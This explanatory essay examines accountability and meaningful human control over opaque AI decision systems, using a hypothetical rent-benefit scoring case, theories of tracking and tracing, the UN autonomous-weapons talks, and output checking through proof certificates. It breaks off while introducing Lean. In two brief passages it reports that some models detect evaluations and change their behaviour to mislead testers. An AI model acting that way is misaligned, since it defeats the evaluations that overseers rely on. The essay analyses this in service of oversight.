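# Accountability and human control when AI decisions cannot be inspected

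## The problem: decisions nobody can follow and people who must answer for them

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a school place or bail. A growing share of that software comes from machine learning, in which developers fit a mathematical model to past cases instead of writing out rules. Busuioc (2020) recounts in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public bodies adopted it on the promise of efficient, low-cost or "neutral" solutions. The people who use such a model often cannot say how it arrived at a given result, yet somebody has to answer for the decision. An inscrutable process is a way of reaching a decision that the people concerned cannot follow step by step; lawyers and philosophers more often call it "opaque", and nearly everyone calls it a "black box". A common reply to worries about such processes is that people remain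 in charge as long as they can check the results.

In a hypothetical case, a man applies to his city for help with the rent. The benefits office uses a model to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that a claim is false, and refuses any claim that scores above 70. He scores 74. He asks the caseworker why, but she can see only the score and the cut-off. Her manager knows that the model did well in last year's trial. The company that built the model won't release its details, which its contract with the city treats as confidential. Even one of the company's engineers, who can list the man's inputs and every number inside the model, cannot say what about him led to a score of 74 rather than 64.

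Here the company is the developer, the city is the deployer, and the cleaner is the person affected. If a second official looks over the refusal before the letter goes out, she is the reviewer.

*Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan’s public sector* analyses interviews from across the country's public sector, in which respondents described digital systems whose outputs they had to accept, follow or work around without clearly understanding how the results came about. AI was one cause of this, but not the main one. It is likely to arrive in offices where staff already defer to systems they only partly understand.

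### Why nobody can read the reasons off the model

A traditional program for scoring benefit claims would contain rules that a person wrote, such as adding ten points if the declared income changed twice in a year. Anyone who can read code can follow it. A trained system instead starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are usually random at first. The developer runs the function on past claims that investigators have already settled, compares its output with the right answers, and has the computer adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a great many rounds, the function predicts well, but nobody picked any of the final values or wrote down a reason for them.

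A model with ten parameters can be easy to follow. If it multiplies each of ten facts by a weight and adds up the results, a clerk can see that frequent changes of address lowered the cleaner's score by twelve points. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, grant that small models may be transparent for this sort of reason. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the facts pass through layers. Each layer mixes the results of the layer before and applies a non-linear step, so the effect of a change of address depends on the cleaner's rent, his hours and everything else at once. No single parameter stands for "moved house too often". An engineer can trace all the arithmetic from input to output, but that does not give her an explanation of the score that a person could follow.

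The size of a model makes the problem worse, because even a reviewer competent to understand it in principle may face more connections than any human could work through. Wood and Rebera add that a developer who retrains a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. Full access doesn't solve the problem either, even if the developer discloses the source code, architecture, trained parameters and datasets. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) holds that even the creators find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision.

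AI decisions can be hard to follow in two ways. We may not know why a trained model gives a particular output for a particular input, or why the training data and procedure produced that model rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls these prediction opacity and learning opacity. It attributes learning opacity partly to features that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as sensitive dependence on starting conditions. Training that starts from slightly different random values may produce a different model.

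Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that data scientists have rigorous methods for interpreting the outputs of such models. But an explanation produced afterwards may not show what caused the result, and the cleaner would need to know the cause if he went to court.

### Closed to whom

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system rather than a property of the system alone, so we must always ask to whom a system is opaque. He builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the relevant elements of the process. The same score may therefore be opaque to different degrees for the engineer, the caseworker and the cleaner.

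Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning identified three reasons why people cannot follow a system's decisions. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment (secrecy), technical illiteracy (lack of expertise) and cognitive mismatch (complexity beyond anyone's understanding).

Secrecy keeps outsiders from inspecting an organisation's decisions, even when the technology is ordinary. In New York City, a matching algorithm assigns children to schools by priority rules and random numbers, and officials don't disclose the process to parents, citing trade secrecy and the fear that families would game it. Müller calls this shallow opacity. Another example is a bank that tells a customer "the system has decided" when it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, at least in principle. Rost (2026),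 in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, puts COMPAS in the same class. American courts use this proprietary statistical tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Trade-secret law keeps its reasoning hidden, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner disclosed it.

People who lack expertise can't use the documents even when they have them. The caseworker would be in this position if the company sent her the code. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's view that governments and judges can deal with this by hiring experts. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the institution has the money and staff, and can tell good experts from bad ones. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) observes that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable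 to judge whether its system is transparent.

Complexity prevents engineers, too, from following a system's decisions. Burrell describes a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and human-scale reasoning. This opacity depends on what experts can find out through research, not only on what they know today. Müller calls it standard, or black-box, opacity.

He reserves the term "deep opacity" for questions that nobody could answer even with perfect expert knowledge of the system, because the answer depends on methods and data that don't exist yet. Suppose the city publishes its benefit records with the names removed. An analyst can say whether known methods could identify the cleaner from them, but not what will happen when somebody combines the records with another database in five years. The city therefore has little basis for assuring anonymity, and the cleaner's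 consent is barely informed. Unlike the cleaner's score of 74, which is a case of standard opacity, what his file may later reveal about him is a case of deep opacity.

In the benefits office the three sources overlap, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside. The confidentiality clause may hide a simple formula that any statistician could explain, or a network that no one can explain. Until somebody lifts the secrecy and brings in an expert, the city can say "it's too complex" in either case.

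### Is inscrutability a choice?

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that officials and critics accept that sentence far too quickly. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, which people make when they focus on the mechanism and forget whoever chose it. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for the job and had grounds, however poor, for that decision. Others can examine those grounds even when they cannot inspect the model.

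He describes two ways of doing so, with terms borrowed from logic. Intensional understanding comes from studying the design, including what the system was for, which requirements it had to meet, and which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Extensional understanding comes from studying inputs, outputs and what happened to people afterwards. Neither involves following the system's calculations. The news organisation ProPublica took the extensional approach with COMPAS and found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

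In one of Kroll's examples, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so repay more reliably. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a proper review would reject the model for relying on them. In Kroll's view, a firm that skips the review, applies learning software to a mass of data and then pleads that nobody can understand the outcome has made a choice, possibly a lazy one, and has committed malpractice. Complexity doesn't excuse the firm, since aviation systems are also complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

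Cofone and Strandburg describe the same suspicion in economic terms, as a principal-agent problem. Such a problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), has interests of its own, and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. In their account, the public is the principal. The agents are public bodies, as well as private firms in fields such as credit, housing and employment, where the law already makes firms serve public purposes. An agent whose effort is hard to observe can skimp on quality, and it can concentrate on avoiding the errors that get noticed. A court system, for example, will try harder to avoid releasing a defendant who reoffends than to avoid detaining many people for no good reason. The city's benefits office has the same incentive, since the local paper is probably more likely to report a fraudulent claim that the office paid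 than an honest one that it refused.

Opacity hides all this, so they advise against accepting the usual excuses for it at face value. Gaming is a serious concern only when the model relies on loose proxies for what it should measure and applicants can easily change those features to gain points without becoming more eligible. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse when a public body has commissioned a custom system, because the contract price already covers the cost of inventing it. As for technical inscrutability, the decision-maker chooses the type of model, and choosing a more explainable one often reduces performance only slightly.

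They also argue that automation moves discretion to whoever designs or buys the system, rather than removing the self-interested human. Amazon once built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on its own hiring records, which favoured men, so the tool put women at a disadvantage. A single decision about data, made by a few people, had replaced the managers' separate decisions and carried the same bias.

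The objection seems almost impossible to answer for a system like the city's, which has one narrow task and a modest set of inputs, and there is probably a simpler model on the market. The city chose the cut-off of 70 and how many honest claimants it was prepared to turn away, and it can explain both choices.

Kroll also concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, that no audit can guarantee to uncover everything a system does, and that in 2018 it was far from settled how to test machine-learning systems from the inside. He wants policy to require a record of the assumptions and choices made and the reasons for thinking the system adequate, rather than an explanation of each output. The cleaner would therefore learn why the city uses the model, but not why he scored 74.

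Large general-purpose models weaken the argument further. Kroll starts from software built for a specific purpose, with requirements to test it against, but a model that drafts letters, writes code and assesses claims has no such list. Extensional study also depends on the system behaving under test as it does in use. Rost points to recent models that detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, a problem that full access to the weights and training logs does not remove. He infers that disclosure addresses secrecy and becomes less effective as the gap in capability between system and overseer widens. That inference rests on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, and Rost acknowledges that the weak results at the highest capability levels might come from weak institutions rather than capable models. But disclosure has a limit that doesn't depend on the ratings.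 When a task needs a large model, the only choice left of the kind Kroll describes is whether to use one at all, and after that, disclosing the parameters, however fully, does not provide reasons for the model's decisions.

### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the cleaner's case, the actor is the benefits office, or perhaps the caseworker, and the forum might be an appeal tribunal, the city council or an auditor.

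Accountability needs explanation, questioning and consequences. If the office publishes a page about its commitment to fairness, it has given an explanation that nobody is in a position to question. If a council committee questions the manager but can do nothing about the answers, there are no consequences. In Rost's assessment of COMPAS, trade secrecy blocks access to the information, and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has a structured forum in which to justify an error. Judgement partly works, since several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools. None of these failings comes from the complexity of the tool, which predicts only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

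Accountability in this sense mostly happens after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses, whereas control has to work before the refusal letter goes out. Bovens's definition requires the actor to justify its conduct, but leaves open whether that means the city's conduct in adopting the model or in refusing this man. An office with extensive test results can justify adopting the model well and still have almost nothing to say about the refusal.

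Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns whether a person deserves blame or credit, which depends on what she knew, should have known and could have done. Müller connects this to opacity by saying that nobody can be responsible for what they cannot know. A caseworker who had no means of telling that the score was wrong may deserve no blame for it. Some writers fear a responsibility gap, where people's own systems cause a harm for which no one can fairly take the blame. But this does not excuse the office from a hearing, and a minister may have to explain to parliament an error that she neither made nor could have foreseen.

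Legal liability, by contrast, is the duty to pay damages or suffer a penalty under a particular rule, and it depends on what a claimant can prove. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation even if nobody there behaved badly. Where the law instead requires proof of a fault or defect and of the harm it caused, inscrutability hurts the victim most, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* predicts that it will remain one of the most critical obstacles to proving causation. The cleaner might therefore have no case in court, even with a forum that will hear him and an office that must reply.

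### The argument from checking results

Suppose, then, that the process stays inscrutable, for whatever reason. The reply that people can check the results comes to this when somebody spells it out:

1. To control a decision is to be able to stop a bad one.
2. People can recognise a bad decision from the output.
3. A competent person does recognise it and can stop it.
4. A forum can make that person, or the institution behind them, answer for what passes.
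5. Checking makes trust unnecessary.

Therefore an inscrutable process costs neither control nor accountability.

Steps 1 to 3 are meant to secure control, and step 4 is meant to secure accountability. Step 5 deals with the remaining worry that everyone in the office is simply trusting what the company says.

The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The idea of control in step 1 is modest, but it is the one most people use. Drivers control their cars without knowing how the brakes work. Some philosophers also require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to someone who understood it. A defender can answer that the power to say no to a decision is what matters to the person it affects.

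Wood and Rebera give a good example for steps 2 and 3. Security staff use an opaque system that flags possible threats, and it flags an unarmed man. A staff member looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon, and takes no further action. She didn't need to know why the system went wrong, and perhaps nobody could have told her. This is an output check, a way to test a result without knowing how it was produced. The example works because the footage shows directly what the system got wrong and because the system could not act until she had looked. Wood and Rebera warn that a human in the loop may lack the time, understanding or independence of mind to intervene. A defender of step 3 means a person who has all three.

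Step 4 fits Bovens's definition rather well, since an institution can justify its conduct without being able to explain how a calculation was made. Executives have long signed off on analyses they did not produce. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that the grounds for a decision can reach the person who authorises it even when one of the sources is opaque, provided that the validation evidence, limitations and uncertainties are passed on in usable form. He adds that an explainable system offers no protection if those qualifications are lost before they reach that person. On this view, a tribunal should ask the manager what she knew about the model's errors and what she did about them.

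Step 5 also has an everyday basis. A shopper who weighs the potatoes at home does not have to rely on the grocer's honesty. If the city can test each result, the company's reputation and motives, the workings of its model and the secrecy clause no longer matter.

Defenders can also reply that, as Kroll remarks, we don't understand how people make decisions either. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) credits Humphreys with seeing, some thirty years ago, that a network can be inscrutable and still be a useful source of knowledge. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that opacity has always been a feature of governing, but that replacing human judgement with an algorithm still matters, because people can question and appeal a flawed human judgement but largely can't keep up with an algorithm that handles millions of decisions a day. Defenders answer that people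 question an algorithm by checking it, and that a city with too few checkers should hire more.

By this argument, the cleaner's case takes very little work, and nobody has to call the engineer. The caseworker gets the score of 74, opens his file, compares the payslips with the tenancy agreement and the rules for rent support, finds that the claim is genuine and pays him. If she doesn't check the file, he appeals, and the tribunal asks her and her manager why they let the refusal stand.

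## What makes human control meaningful

Suppose the caseworker has a button on her screen that cancels a refusal. Most people would hesitate to say that she controls the refusals she passes after a glance at the score. The button helps the cleaner only if the caseworker would press it when a claim is genuine, and a person who sees only a score and a cut-off has no particular reason to press it for one claimant rather than another. But if control is simply the ability to stop a bad decision, as in the first step of the argument from checking, she controls every refusal that leaves the office, including those she barely looked at.

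Diplomats and philosophers have argued for more than ten years over what has to be added to such a button. They began with weapons.

### From weapons to cars and offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, set out the principle in papers from 2014 and 2015. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) states the principle as a demand that people, not computers, ultimately control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Supporters preferred "control" to "human in the loop", which is vague, and to "judgment", which is more passive. "Meaningful" drew attention to the quality of the control. Officials and scholars widely adopted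 the phrase, but without a detailed theory of what it meant, lawyers and engineers could not derive rules from it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply a theory of meaningful human control that would apply beyond weapons, because transport accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect someone's life as much as a military operation can. They use self-driving cars as a further example and hold that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning, which would include a decision about the cleaner's rent.

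Governments have not agreed on what makes human control meaningful either. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which countries have banned blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of governmental experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States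 had entered the conference proposing five years of work on non-binding guidelines, as WGCU reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to secure it. States should keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command. They should limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks it can carry out alone, so that the people in charge can anticipate its effects. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time. A commander could do all of this without knowing how the weapon recognises a tank.

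The July 2026 draft went further, with a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the way the weapons operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised that paragraph, but the final report that governments adopted in early September contains none of the four words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, although the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the remaining text requires people to be able to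 understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. An army might meet that requirement by testing a weapon thoroughly, even if its engineers could not explain any of its choices.

The negotiators disagreed about when control has to happen, which is a substantive question even though they did not reach this wording by philosophical argument and some had weapons programmes to protect. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. Shortly before the negotiators adopted their report, Turkey's delegate said that its references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate went further and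 wanted to let each state choose its own forms and methods of control, in which case the word "control" would rule out very little.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with the philosophy of free will. Some philosophers believe that people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape the ordinary causes that act on them. On that view, handing a decision to a machine seems to remove human responsibility for it, because a machine has no such power. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes, provided that those actions come about in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which calls this right way "guidance control".

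Guidance control concerns the process in a person that leads to an action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. This mechanism has to respond to reasons. When there is a strong reason to act or not to act, it must enable the person to recognise that reason and act on it across a fairly wide range of situations. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, accept that he ought to go out, and be unable to do it. His mechanism fails to respond to a reason he acknowledges.

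The mechanism must also be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and she must have formed both views from the evidence. Brainwashing destroys this ownership even when the victim still behaves in an orderly and sensible way. Settling an important matter by tossing a coin doesn't, because the person knows she is relying on chance and can't blame the coin afterwards.

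Fischer and Ravizza's account of control does not require the ability to stop. They ask what someone would have done if the reasons had been different in order to learn about the mechanism that actually led to her action, without assuming that she could have brought the other situation about. In John Locke's example, a man in a locked room stays for his own reasons, because he enjoys the company, although he could not have left.

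A defender of step 1 will fairly reply that this is about blame, whereas the cleaner cares about getting his rent paid. But a power to refuse doesn't help him if nobody would use it on his behalf. An office protects him only if different facts about him would lead it to a different decision.

Having a person in the loop is not enough to make human control meaningful. A city caseworker can cancel a model's refusal, but she can't move the cut-off or replace the records the model learned from, and those may matter more to whether the city treats people fairly. She may also have too little information, or too few options, to do anything useful when she reviews a refusal.

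Causal influence alone does not make human control meaningful. A caseworker has causal influence if no letter goes out until she clicks. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can have such influence while lacking the capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or without being in a position to understand what the system can really do. This also matters in court, because criminal responsibility, unlike strict liability, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law that simply made the person at the button responsible could be unfair and hard to enforce.

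### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to machines by treating the people and the devices together as the mechanism. They then use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to reformulate responsiveness to reasons.

Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief may still not count as knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you are making coffee, rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's final between the same two men. You come back, see Federer serve for the match, and switch off, believing he will win. He does go on to win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, knowing something means that your belief tracks the fact, so that you would not hold it if it were false and would hold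 it if it were true.

A system under meaningful human control has to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. A targeting system, for example, must report children at a site if, and only if, they are there. When the moral reasons change, the system's behavior must change too. A system that works with probabilities can qualify without being perfect, but somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond, based on its purpose.

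A system can produce good results without tracking the relevant reasons. In a well-known example from machine learning, a program sorted the photographs of wolves and huskies it was given without a mistake. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow and the huskies did not. It would have labeled a husky photographed on snow as a wolf.

### Tracing

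For an AI system, ownership means that people can trace what it does back to someone's understanding. Philosophers of responsibility already use tracing for individuals. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be unable to control anything at that moment, but we trace the accident back to his earlier decision to drink and then drive. If someone had secretly drugged him instead, we would trace the accident to that person.

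When a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to any of several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the pilot of an aircraft with a collision-avoidance system, which takes over when another plane comes dangerously close. Before he flies, the pilot has a duty to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later cannot override a manoeuvre he should have overridden, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. But he also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his part, responsibility may trace back to one of them. Designers therefore have an obligation not to make such checks impossible or unduly hard.

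The resulting definition is fairly strict. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this requirement to help prevent accidents as well as to establish who is to blame for them. The person most likely to prevent an accident is someone who knows the system's limits and knows that they will answer for it.

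### Three hard cases

In an example from the literature on weapons, an operator sits at a console and presses a button whenever a light goes on. The button could just as well send refusal letters. On his own, the operator meets neither condition, because he would press the button whether the target was a hospital or a tank, and he doesn't know what turns the light on. He is free not to press it, though, so by step 1 he is in control.

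However, tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, including the light. Both conditions may hold if engineers have made the light respond to the right facts, and the commander who installed it knows when it fails and accepts responsibility for its failures. In that case there is meaningful human control, but the operator contributes nothing to it and could be replaced by a wire. He also does nothing to correct the problem if the light is badly designed or if nobody upstream knows its limits.

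If the city's model never refused a genuine claim, and would not do so if the claims were different, it would track the facts and the city's reasons for paying rent support, even if no one could say how. Tracing depends on whether the manager is in a position to understand what the model can do and what its use leads to. She does not need to understand its parameters, just as nobody expects the pilot to have read the code of the collision-avoidance system. So, as worded, neither tracking nor tracing requires an inspectable process.

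However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. In the imaginary case, we know that the model is always right because the description stipulates it, but the city has no such assurance about its model. If the city cannot show that the model responds to the right reasons, the model is not under meaningful human control, however good it is in fact. Whether the city can get enough evidence without inspecting the model's internals is a separate question.

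The remaining case reverses this one. A simple rule in a traditional program adds ten points to the risk score if declared income changed twice in a year. Suppose the cleaner works for two contractors, his hours go up and down, and he loses his rent support because of the rule. Tracing is easy to satisfy, since the officials who adopted the rule can read it, foresee whom it will affect and expect complaints about it. But the rule adds the same ten points whether a claimant has lied or worked irregular shifts, so it does not track the reason that matters, which is whether the claim is honest. Anyone who can read the rule can find this fault quickly, but that does not make the rule respond to the cleaner's circumstances.

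This case is harder if the council knew that the rule would turn away honest people with irregular jobs and kept it to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who, to gain an advantage, uses a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They say that she has meaningful control, since the weapon does what she wants even though her reasons are bad, and that she is clearly to blame. By the same logic, the council has full control of its bad rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good.

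### Whose reasons

That verdict depends on the view that the system should track the council's reasons rather than the cleaner's. The definition requires only that the reasons belong to human beings, who may be operators, designers, lawmakers or others involved. Deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

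In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged the reasons a system might respond to on a scale from near to distant. For example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it to get home, and she wants to get home so that she can go to bed early and do her job well the next day. Nearer reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. A system should respond to both near and distant reasons so that nobody's responsibility is left unaccounted for.

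Critics have objected that most of the items on such a scale are not reasons in the sense that matters. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain has a motivating reason, which is a state of her mind. But if the sky will stay clear all day, she has no normative reason to take it, because no fact counts in favour of doing so. Similarly, a benefits manager may believe that people who move house often are cheats. A model that follows her belief will refuse a man who moved because his landlord sold the building, even though the facts that bear on his claim support paying him.

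The critics think the theory's own origins favour the normative reading. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motivating reason, since she wants it and believes it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she fails to respond to the facts that count against taking it. A tracking condition modelled on guidance control should therefore concern such facts.

This seems right, but on the normative reading the commander's weapon does not respond to the reasons she has, which are reasons not to attack. Tracking therefore fails and she no longer has meaningful control, though nobody doubts that she is guilty. The best repair is probably to use tracing to assign blame, as with the drunk driver, and to keep tracking as a test of whether the system acts as it should.

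A related worry is that tracking may not help identify the responsible person. Many moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, treat every reason as a reason for everyone. On these theories, a child in the road gives the driver, the car maker and a passer-by the same reason to want the car to stop. A car that brakes for her tracks the reasons of all three, so tracking cannot single out one of them as responsible. It can do so only if some reasons belong to particular people, for example because a driver owes a duty of care that a passer-by does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on such roles when they say that responsibility depends partly on a person's position in a recognised system of duties.

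### Finding out from the outside

Tracking concerns what a system would do, including in situations that never come up. From a year of correct refusals, the city learns only how the model handled that year's claims. To learn more, the office can change one fact in a file and leave the rest alone. If it gives the model a copy of the cleaner's claim with steady hours and the score drops from 74 to 40, the office learns, without inspecting the model's parameters, that the irregular hours raised the score.

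The difficulty is knowing which fact to change. The husky program would have passed any number of tests with dogs on grass. Someone had to suspect that the snow mattered, and inspecting the program is one way to form that suspicion. Tracking and tracing do not require inspection, but inspection can provide evidence that tracking needs, and is sometimes the easiest way to get it. Outside tests also cover only the version the office tested, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it and so mislead the testers.

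Engineers can also limit the situations a system can get into, which leaves fewer hypothetical cases to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still remain under meaningful human control if separate lanes keep it from ever meeting any. The limits on area, duration and targets in the Geneva draft work similarly. A benefits office could let its model score only the kinds of claim on which staff have tested it well and send the rest to a person. Somebody then has to sort the claims and may misplace a complicated one, such as that of a man with two employers and changing hours.

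### One person or several

Tracing requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use, but organisations tend to divide this understanding between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Although everyone is competent in their own way and nobody means any harm, the system is outside meaningful human control, and the result is a responsibility gap. The benefits office has the same division if the company's engineer knows how often the model fails on irregular incomes and the manager knows only that complaints will come to her.

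Under the definition, the engineer and the manager cannot satisfy the condition jointly, and I think this is right for a practical reason.

An engineer who knows a model's limits has little motive to raise the alarm if they expect someone else to be held responsible. A manager who trusts the model too much sees no reason to raise it, even if they expect to take the blame.

The harder objection is that the job may be too big for one person. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to weigh before sending out an autonomous weapon:

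- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether her staff could switch it off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

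A procedure requiring her to consider all this does not ensure that she can. People who depend on computers for their decisions may also feel less responsible for the consequences, so a legal duty to take responsibility doesn't guarantee the awareness that tracing requires. The definition is not very strict, since a person need only be "in the position to understand", and the pilot may rely on mechanics. But it doesn't specify how much a person may take on trust from others before the understanding is no longer her own.

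### From conditions to requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended their conditions as guidance for designers. A design team would first identify whose reasons count, what those reasons are and how responsive the system must be to each. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A self-driving car should follow all official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. The team would then design the surroundings, such as separate lanes, and finally the human side. For a car with assisted cruise control, that means studying whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when the car needs them, and changing training and licensing if they are not.

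The engineers who took up the idea faced the dispute about reasons. In 2018, Calvert and colleagues used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. This definition is convenient because a designer can hope to detect an intention from the way someone turns the wheel, while no sensor detects what counts in favour of a turn. But a driver who is late may intend to do 90 in a 50 zone. A car built to follow the driver's intentions would speed up, while one built to follow the lawmakers' reasons would not. The two conditions don't determine which of these a team should build, but the team has to choose before it can write any requirements.

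A system must respond to the relevant reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions, but someone still has to decide how many is sufficient for cruise control, for a missile and for rent support. The Geneva drafters left similar room for judgment with the word "context-appropriate". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, objected to wording that separated the section on testing, training and legal review from states' legal obligations. For the benefits office, someone has to decide what share of honest claimants the model may turn away before the city must concede that the model is not responding to their reasons.

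## Checking the result instead of the process

The second step in the argument from checking is that people can recognise a bad decision from the output. This is most convincing in mathematics, where nobody has to decide what share of wrong answers to accept, and a check can be so strict that it no longer matters who or what produced the answer. If people can do without following the process in any field, it should be this one. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures with arguments so long that hardly anyone has read them through.

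### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose you need two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. With pencil and paper, you would probably try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and twenty-two primes would fail before you reached 83. But if somebody gives you the answer, 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. As the numbers get longer, the search gets harder much faster than the multiplication does.

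Multiplying the two numbers gives the same result whether they came from a professor, a lucky guess or a neural network, so you can check the answer without judging its source.

Negative answers are harder to check. If somebody tells you that no such numbers exist, you can't check the claim with one multiplication. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes this difficulty with solvers, programs that security analysts use to search for attacks on a system. When a solver finds an attack, it can display it for anyone to try. When it reports that no attack exists, the analyst has nothing to try, so a bug in the solver can falsely assure her that the system is safe.

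The way round this is to make the solver produce a certificate, a written argument that a much simpler program can check. Imagine two switches, A and B, and four conditions:

1. A or B is on.
2. A is on or B is off.
3. A is off or B is on.
4. A or B is off.

No setting of the switches meets all four conditions, and the certificate proving this has two lines. If A is off, conditions 1 and 2 require B to be both on and off, so A must be on. If A is on, conditions 3 and 4 also require B to be both on and off, which is impossible. Each line lists the conditions it uses, so the checking program doesn't have to search. Philipp's checkers processed certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes this way.

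### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the AI proofs discussed here come with a version in Lean, a proof assistant. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the software breaks the proof into elementary steps. Lean's small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows logically from the axioms or from something it has already checked.

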